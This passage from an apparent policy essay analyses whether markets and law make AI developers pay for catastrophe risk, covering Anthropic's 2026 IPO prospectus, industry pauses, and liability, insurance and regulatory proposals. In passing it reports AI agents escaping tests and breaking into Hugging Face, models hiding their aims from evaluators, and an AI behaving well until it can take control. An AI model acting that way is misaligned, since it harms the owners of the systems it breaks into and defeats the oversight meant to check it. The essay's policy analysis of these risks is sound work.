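Anthropic released a new version of Opus ten days after the essay. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) mentions the timing and reports that some analysts doubt any leading developer would slow down if that gave its rivals an advantage. Amodei was asking for a common slowdown, so the release doesn't make him a hypocrite. A factory owner can support a pollution tax on every factory without volunteering to pay it alone. But the release does mean that the essay has so far cost Anthropic little, since giving a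 few outsiders desks and access is cheap compared with holding back a model for a year.

AI companies might lose nothing by slowing down together. In the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to test, each ended up $5 billion better off when both tested than when neither did. Companies that slowed down together could also spend less on chips and sell their existing models for longer. Outsiders would be somewhat safer, but customers would wait longer for better products, and competition authorities would want to know whether the companies had slowed down for safety or to profit from the delay.

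On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei went further and promised that the company would pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. He also said it would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Taken literally, the promise to pace doesn't depend on what rivals do, unlike the February policy. Zvi, who had read the prospectus three weeks earlier, concluded that apart from the evaluators Anthropic would pace itself only if the whole industry did. The promise will matter most if one of Anthropic's models fails a test while a competitor is ready to launch.

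### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed the prospectus that a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq under the symbol ANT since 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it.

Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so Anthropic had more reason to be accurate in it than in a blog post. The risk of lawsuits also encourages companies to mention everything that might go wrong. The finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in such filings. A warning in Anthropic's prospectus is therefore weak evidence that the company considers the danger likely. Its statements about its costs and revenue are more informative.

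Anthropic warns of human extinction and says that people within the company share the concern. It also expects that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are, partly because the models have become better at hiding their aims. Nolan quotes its warning that models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to correct it.

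Anthropic takes both sides on whether safety pays. In a draft of the prospectus that Wang and Soni read in September, the company said it believed "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. Amodei, who heads the company, had already made the same argument by December 2025, when Anthropic was doing very well by selling to businesses. He expressed the convergence view, saying that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025).

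But Anthropic also said in the draft that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. It called the work resource-intensive and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. It did not say how much it spends on safety. Earlier in September it had disclosed that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. That is well below the 20% OpenAI once promised, but OpenAI's figure was a share of all the computing power it had secured by 2023, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. The week in July may also not be typical of Anthropic's year.

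Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledges its safety measures may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A year without a new model wouldn't eliminate 80% of sales, since many customers switched to the newest Claude only because it was available. But they could just as easily switch to a competitor's newest model.

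Enforcing usage rules can also cost a company revenue. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its $33.24 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. The company keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them. Some may have broken only commercial terms, so the figure doesn't measure dangerous use. Still, a company that enforced its rules twice as fast would lose some of this income sooner, and its ordinary customers would probably notice no difference.

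Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is part of staying at the frontier. It would still have bills to pay if it delayed a release. The Tech Portal reports $69.8 billion of commitments due within 12 months, nearly all for computing, or about $5.8 billion a month. The company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public. It could therefore survive a delay of several months, and hurrying would protect its market share and stock price.

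Anthropic includes rapid progress in its list of risks. It warns that, now that models contribute to research, AI might advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* sees a paradox in the company's claim that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer. The claim is consistent, since researchers may need a powerful model to study what goes wrong in powerful models, but it allows a company to describe almost any advance as a contribution to safety.

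Anthropic expects to suffer if another developer's AI causes a disaster, because the public and regulators might react against the whole industry. That gives it a financial reason to want careful rivals and to support rules that bind them. The shared risk also reduces the financial benefit of being careful alone, since a company that avoids accidents would still bear some of the losses from its competitors' mistakes.

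### Harm to shareholders and harm to everyone else

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticizes the prospectus for covering AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders but not the harm its products could do to everyone else. The prospectus even lists the company's frankness as a financial risk, because people could quote its warnings against it in court. Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, wants Anthropic to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about harm to outsiders.

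Chakravorti accepts that Anthropic's prospectus thoroughly covers what could go wrong for investors, which is the purpose of a prospectus. His complaint is that no document covers the total harm (H in the company's calculation described earlier) as the prospectus covers the company's own loss (L).

Chakravorti's examples come from a register of 103 AI risks he compiled in a project with Oxfam. They include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, a Polish doctor who lost skills by relying on software, and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material. These people suffered real harm and had little say, but the cases don't involve Anthropic's products and are far from catastrophic. A register of past harm is of little use for judging a disaster that hasn't happened. His stronger argument is that some harms to outsiders will eventually cost shareholders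 money, so investors ought to want the second document too.

### How the choices compare

The table leaves out the restricted release of Mythos Preview, because the high price Anthropic charged for access makes it unclear whether the company gave anything up.

| Choice | What the company gave up | What came first | Did it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team, 2023 | A fifth of its existing computing power, most of it apparently never delivered | No incident | No |
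| OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases, 2025 | Nothing, as the clause allows weaker safeguards | Competition | Yes |
| Anthropic's new policy, February 2026 | Nothing, as it withdrew a promise to pause | Competition | Yes |
| Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms | Government business | Pressure to be less cautious | No |
| OpenAI's pause in August | Two weeks of some training, longer for its largest run | The attack on Hugging Face | No |
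| Anthropic's paused tests and training environments | Several weeks of some work | Break-ins by its own models | No |
| Anthropic's delayed training run | More than a month | Worry about theft | No |
| OpenAI's pause in September | Tool-based work with its best models | Another escape by an agent | No |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | An October release | Failed internal tests, after months of scrutiny | No |
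| Amodei's call to pace the frontier | Access for outside evaluators, so far | Incidents across the industry | Yes, apart from the evaluators |

People who think markets underpay for preventing catastrophe can argue that companies accepted short delays but avoided open-ended ones. OpenAI apparently never delivered most of the computing power it promised, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause before the pledge became expensive to keep. The commitments that would matter most in an emergency now depend on what competitors do.

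A supporter of convergence would answer that no court or regulator ordered any of the pauses. The companies judged that a model they couldn't control wasn't worth rushing, and they kept growing during the pauses. Anthropic's record share sale came less than three months after its pauses, so investors evidently didn't think caution had ruined the company.

The timing fits the intermediate view best. Companies loosened their commitments in 2025 and early 2026, when no AI had yet carried out a break-in on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, and most of the pauses came within about ten weeks of that attack. The pressure has continued since then. The Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic a formal demand for information in October, and a coalition of advocacy groups has accused Anthropic and other developers in court of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. If the intermediate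 view is right, companies will become less cautious once the investigations end and the public loses interest, but it is too early to know whether they will.

The sample is small, however, and the break-ins gave companies information as well as bad publicity. An engineer who learns that agents can escape a test has a reason to stop the test even if nobody else finds out. The Pentagon dispute doesn't fit any of the market explanations well.

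### What founders and employees believe

Many people at AI companies think their work could kill everyone, and some have left jobs because of it. Anthropic's founders say they left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first from the start, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, who led the experiment with deliberately planted faults, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade above 10%. His colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in September to warn about the danger, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested.

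Conviction can change what a company is willing to buy. Suppose its leaders count each dollar of harm to outsiders as w dollars of loss to the company. They will then keep spending on prevention until

−p′(x) × [L + w(H − L)] = 1

With w at zero, this is the profit-seeking company from before, and with w at one it does what society would want. In Ball's example, a $10 billion programme cut the chance of a $5 trillion attack by half a percentage point, and a company worth $800 billion declined to pay for it. The programme becomes worthwhile when

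0.005 × ($800 billion + w × $4,200 billion) = $10 billion

which gives a w of about 0.29. Leaders who cared about strangers' losses less than a third as much as their own company's would fund it. Moderate conviction can therefore do a lot, but the public has no way to measure w.

Conviction can also be a reason to hurry. Suppose two companies are racing to build the first very powerful system. If the careful company wins, the risk of disaster is 5%, and if its rival wins, it is 15%. Each has an even chance, so the overall risk is 10%. By pausing, the careful company could cut the risk from its own system to 3%, but its chance of winning would fall to 20%. The overall risk would become

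0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 15% = 12.6%

A company that cared only about the public would carry on. But if the rival were just as careful, pausing would reduce the overall risk from 5% to 4.6%. The decision depends on how dangerous the company thinks its competitors are, and every company has reasons to think well of itself. A company that wanted only profit would also refuse to pause alone, so clauses that make caution conditional on rivals are very weak evidence of their writers' motives.

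Some critics argue that competition will leave the frontier to people with fewer scruples, because a company whose leaders were too cautious would run out of money or fall behind. A frontier developer needs enormous sums for computing power, and the investors and suppliers who provide them expect a return. Anthropic is particularly exposed to this pressure because Google and Amazon are its shareholders, its suppliers and resellers of its models.

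### What Anthropic's legal structure permits

Anthropic has tried to protect its leaders from this pressure. Its status as a public benefit corporation lets directors weigh interests besides stockholders', but Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight each deserves. Directors could defend delaying a model for a year, at a cost of $20 billion, as serving the public, but they could also defend releasing the same model next week after an informed discussion of the risks.

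Someone harmed by the release couldn't sue the directors for getting the balance wrong, because Delaware allows only stockholders with a large enough holding to bring such a case. The company must report periodically on how it has served the public, but Chakravorti notes that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. According to experts interviewed for *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. OpenAI has the same legal status.

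Anthropic has a less common feature, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect four of the company's seven directors. The trustees are meant to have little financial interest in the company's success, so they could choose directors who would accept a costly delay. They are not required to do so, and Zvi thinks the Trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

The seven founders also share control of a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes, so ordinary shareholders who disliked a pause could sell their shares but couldn't stop it. This control lasts until about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. The founders would keep it even if they became less cautious. The newspaper says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees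 decided the founders were no longer devoted to safety and the trustees' directors tried to change course. In Zvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

OpenAI's history suggests that employees might decide such a dispute. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI used its legal power to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The employees may have thought the board was wrong, but many also owned stakes in the company and were about to sell part of those stakes at a valuation of about $86 billion.

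## Proposals to make developers bear the cost of catastrophes

Founders and employees may choose to care about strangers' losses, but a law could make those losses the company's own, which economists call internalizing them. The most obvious law, making a developer pay for all the harm its AI does, would fail for the largest disasters because the developer couldn't pay and there might be nobody left to collect. Lawyers and economists have proposed several ways around this. A proposal does more to prevent catastrophe if the developer bears the cost beforehand, if the cost can reflect harm greater than the company is worth, and if the proposal doesn't depend on a court or a victim surviving.

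### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes two changes to American law. Someone injured by an AI system now usually has to prove that the developer was careless. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares this with a case against a driver, where the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. A developer that took every standard precaution would probably win, even if its engineers knew the precautions were inadequate. One of the changes he wants is for courts to apply strict liability, which makes a company pay however careful it was, as the law already does with people who use dynamite or keep tigers.

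Even under strict liability, a company can't pay more than it has. Weil therefore also proposes that when an AI does limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse, courts add punitive damages to make the developer pay for the larger risk.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI that runs a clinical trial and tricks people into taking part. The drug injures 100 of them, causing $100,000 of harm to each and $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims receives another $20 million. The developer therefore pays for the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, while the courts still work.

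Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A victim's punitive damages are

S = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ)

Here N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to compensate, Cₚ is the victim's own loss, and Cₜ is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected. In the clinical trial, Cₚ / Cₜ is 1%, which gives the $20 million. If the trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong, Cₜ would be $1 million instead of $10 million, and each victim would receive $200 million. The developer's expected bill would still be $2 billion.

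The last fraction compares how closely each kind of injury is tied to the catastrophe. Eₚ is 1 if precautions that halve the victim's risk also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut the risk of catastrophe by only a tenth. Eₐ is the average across all the injuries. Suppose the same AI does $10 million of harm by deceiving patients, where Eₚ is 1, and another $10 million by misreading doses, where Eₚ is 0.2. The deceived patients would share about $1.67 billion of the $2 billion, and the others about $330 million. The developer would then have the most reason to prevent the deception.

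The scheme works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times the largest insurable one, but if there are ten, only ten times. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he put the largest available insurance policies at about $10 billion. Counting insurance alone, punitive damages could therefore cover a $10 trillion disaster with 1,000 near misses, but only a $100 billion disaster with ten, which is a fiftieth of the damage from the cyberattack in Ball's example.

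An AI that behaves well until it can take control might cause no near misses, and Weil accepts that his proposal would then deter very little. He also worries that developers might learn to prevent the small, visible accidents without reducing the large risk. The last fraction in his formula is meant to discourage this, but a developer that eliminated every small accident would have no victims to pay, even if the large risk remained.

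Juries would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. If the jury in the clinical trial case had chosen 2% instead of 0.2%, the damages would have been ten times higher, at $20 billion, and experts' estimates of AI risk differ by more than a factor of ten. Weil replies that juries can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. Any regulator deciding how strict to be also has to estimate this risk, before seeing how the system fails.

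The legal obstacles may be harder to overcome. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victim's actual damages would be constitutional, and the award in the clinical trial case is 200 times actual damages. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt his plan. A statute could remove the need to prove malice, but any constitutional limit on the size of awards would still apply.

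Near-miss damages might have changed what happened after the attack on Hugging Face, whose chief executive said the company couldn't afford a long lawsuit. If a jury had found that OpenAI's test carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the award would have been $100 million, enough to attract lawyers who work for a share of the winnings. But a developer that discovered its own near miss would have more reason to keep quiet about it, so the scheme would work better alongside a legal duty to report incidents.

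### Sharing the bill among rivals

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when one developer can't pay the full cost of a catastrophe, the others should pay the rest. Similarly, when an insurance company fails, American states already make other insurers cover its customers' claims.

Suppose there are five developers, each worth $800 billion, and one of them causes Ball's $5 trillion attack. Today the victims could collect at most $800 billion. Under Friedman's plan they could collect $4 trillion, which would bankrupt all five companies. The companies would also gain under the plan by paying jointly for the $10 billion safety programme that one such company turned down earlier, because it would be worth $4 billion to each of them, or $20 billion in total.

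Each developer would also have a reason to watch its rivals. Friedman expects developers to agree on safety standards, commission audits of one another and share alignment tools that they now have little reason to give away. They might form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as many large law firms have done. Five companies can agree on this more easily than 8 billion people, but each would still prefer the other four to pay for it.

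A company might take more risks if its rivals will pay for the damage. Friedman would limit this by making the responsible company spend everything it has before anyone else pays. Its owners would lose as much as they do now, and the AI industry, instead of the victims, would bear the rest. However, he also suggests sparing a company whose collapse might be dangerous, for example because a less careful owner could acquire its talent and technology. A company that expected to be spared would have less to lose than it does today.

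Cooperation on safety could also turn into collusion. Competitors that meet to agree on testing could agree to delay cheaper models or set standards that a new company couldn't afford to meet. Friedman believes that genuine safety agreements would survive American antitrust law, but he would add an explicit exemption to be sure. The broader the exemption, the harder it would be for the authorities to stop an agreement that mainly raised prices.

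Careful companies could end up paying for reckless ones. Friedman would charge riskier companies more, but would judge risk by measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mostly reflect how big a company is. A large developer with excellent safeguards could owe more than a small one with none, and would have no power to inspect a rival that refused.

The amount an industry can pay is also limited. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that letting victims collect from several responsible parties raises the largest payable harm by less than a factor of ten. In the example, it rises fivefold. And if courts rarely find any developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges, its rivals will face little risk of having to pay.

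### When insurance would make AI safer

Insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful, because insured people have less to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers more than offset this effect by monitoring their customers, charging riskier ones more and paying for safety research. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund the paper.

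Insurers can improve safety only where companies would otherwise take too little care. When a product injures its buyer, pressure from customers and concern for its reputation already push the company towards safety, so Trout finds that insurers have little to add. They can help most with rare, very large accidents that hurt third parties. One of Trout's examples, published seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes.

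Insurance makes a developer pay for the risk of such an accident before it happens. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, full cover will cost at least $100 million a year. Halving the risk would save the developer about $50 million a year, provided the insurer could see the improvement. A company that expects to go bankrupt in a disaster has no reason to buy this cover, so the government would have to require it. Trout cites studies of environmental damage, including one on oil drilling. They found that companies unable to pay for accidents took more risks and that compulsory insurance could help.

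Insurers don't always behave as Trout hopes. Some have undercharged to win customers, and others have helped their customers avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. He therefore opposes a broad requirement that developers could satisfy with any policy. He would require cover only for catastrophes, encourage the largest developers to use a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, and forbid them to insure themselves through subsidiaries they own. Weil instead expects competition to keep prices accurate, since an insurer that charges too little will lose money on claims. That works for losses that occur every few years, but an insurer could go decades without finding out that it had undercharged for a rare disaster.

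Compulsory insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticised the draft for suggesting that insurance could work without liability. If the law doesn't make a developer pay for a kind of harm, its liability insurer won't have to pay either, and the premium won't reflect the risk of that harm.

The premium also doesn't reflect harm above the policy's limit. An insurer that has promised $10 billion loses the same amount in a $10 billion disaster as in a $5 trillion one, so it has no reason to reward a precaution that would keep the first from growing into the second. Weil (2026) concedes this in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, but argues that it matters less than it seems because better containment, monitoring and protection against theft would reduce both insurable and catastrophic losses.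 This spillover argument is more convincing when applied to what insurers want than to what customers want, since insurers would be paying for harm to outsiders. But it has the same weakness if an AI behaves well only where the insurer can check.

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest that investors could supply extra cover through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund and receive high interest from the developer, but lose the money if a specified disaster happens. Developers with better safety ratings would pay less interest. Because the money is already in the fund, victims could be paid even if the developer became insolvent. A measurable event could trigger payment before a court had ruled.

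Reti, who runs a start-up that measures AI risk, and Weil estimate that if five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could initially support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The upper figure is one ten-thousandth of the damage in Ball's example. A reader objected that after the disasters people most fear, there would be "no courts, no measurement, no industry".

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that making developers strictly liable could also harm the people it is meant to protect, by raising their insurance costs by more than the extra safety is worth to them. Whether it would depends on how much safer strict liability would make AI, which nobody has measured.

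### Rules that apply before the harm

Damages and premiums let developers choose their own precautions. Some laws instead require particular steps before any accident happens. The EU's AI Act requires companies to test their most capable general-purpose models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. California requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. New York's law is similar and takes full effect in 2027.

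The White House has spent a year trying to override state AI laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors who report to federal officials. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, risk disclosure and incident reports. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, announced in November that she was rewriting it so that stronger state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues report that her version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models. Developers have less commercial reason to restrict this use than any other dangerous use.

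Penalties under existing laws are small compared with the harm from a catastrophe. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue was about $138 million for 2025, and will be at least $1 billion for 2026. Even $1 billion is one five-thousandth of the damage in Ball's example. California counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion of damage or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, but its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

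However, a fine for breaking a rule doesn't have to match the harm. A speeding ticket costs far less than a fatal crash, but it still slows drivers down because the police can issue it before anyone dies. If a developer could save $50 million by skipping a required test, a 10% chance of a $1 billion fine would make skipping it unprofitable on average. The same fine wouldn't persuade the developer to fund the $10 billion programme, even if the developer were certain to be caught. The EU can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, which could cost a developer much more than the fine.

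If a law fines developers for breaking their own plans, they can reduce the risk of a fine by promising less. Outside audits might prevent this, but under most current proposals the developer would choose and pay the auditor. Weil compares this arrangement to the one before the 2008 financial crisis, when credit-rating agencies competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated. Some proposals would also protect developers from lawsuits if they did well in an audit, which would give them a reason to do no more than the protection required.

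The table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | When the developer feels the cost | Largest harm it can reflect | If no court or victim survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | After the harm | What the company can pay | It collects nothing |
| Near-miss damages | After a smaller accident | Far more than the company, if near misses are common | It has worked only if a near miss came first |
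| Shared residual liability | After the harm, though rivals may press for caution earlier | What the industry can pay | It collects nothing |
| Compulsory insurance | Every year, through premiums | The policy's limit | The developer has already paid for the insured part of the risk |
| Catastrophe bonds | Every year, through interest | The money in the fund | The developer has already paid for the covered part of the risk |
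| Required tests, audits and plans | Before or soon after release | Any size, if the rule demands the right precaution | The precaution is already in place |

Fear of liability can also make a developer cautious in advance, but only up to the amount in the third column. Required precautions are the only entry that doesn't depend on somebody's ability to pay, but they do depend on regulators knowing what to require. Weil doubts that regulators know this, since nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe. He argues that rules can spread established methods but give companies little reason to look for better ones. Liability doesn't fully solve that problem either, because rivals can copy a safety discovery without paying for it. He would use prizes and public funding to support such research.

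### Whether customers make the rules unnecessary

Someone who thinks that what makes AI safe is largely what makes it a good product could object that these laws burden companies whose customers already demand safety. On this view, a bank that wants a trustworthy agent will test it more thoroughly than a regulator would, and writing compliance reports takes time that engineers could spend fixing the agent. Differing state laws would add to the burden. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned that smaller businesses would suffer most and might withdraw from some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

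Schruers's group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate supports a single national law more than it supports no law at all. The burden on small businesses is also a weaker objection to the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a scale few companies can afford.

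Weil answers the main objection by arguing that customers press for safety when they are the ones in danger. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing company, to certify electrical goods, and the tests stay rigorous because buyers don't want a toaster to burn down their own house. But an AI that breaks into a stranger's computers may not harm its user.

If customers had already made a developer careful enough, most of these rules would cost it little. It would already be running the tests, so it would pay only for the paperwork, and it would pay less for insurance than its rivals. The rules would cost much more for a developer that had been doing less than they require. But a badly written rule could cost even the most careful developer money without making anyone safer, for example by requiring 50 tests when five would reveal just as much.
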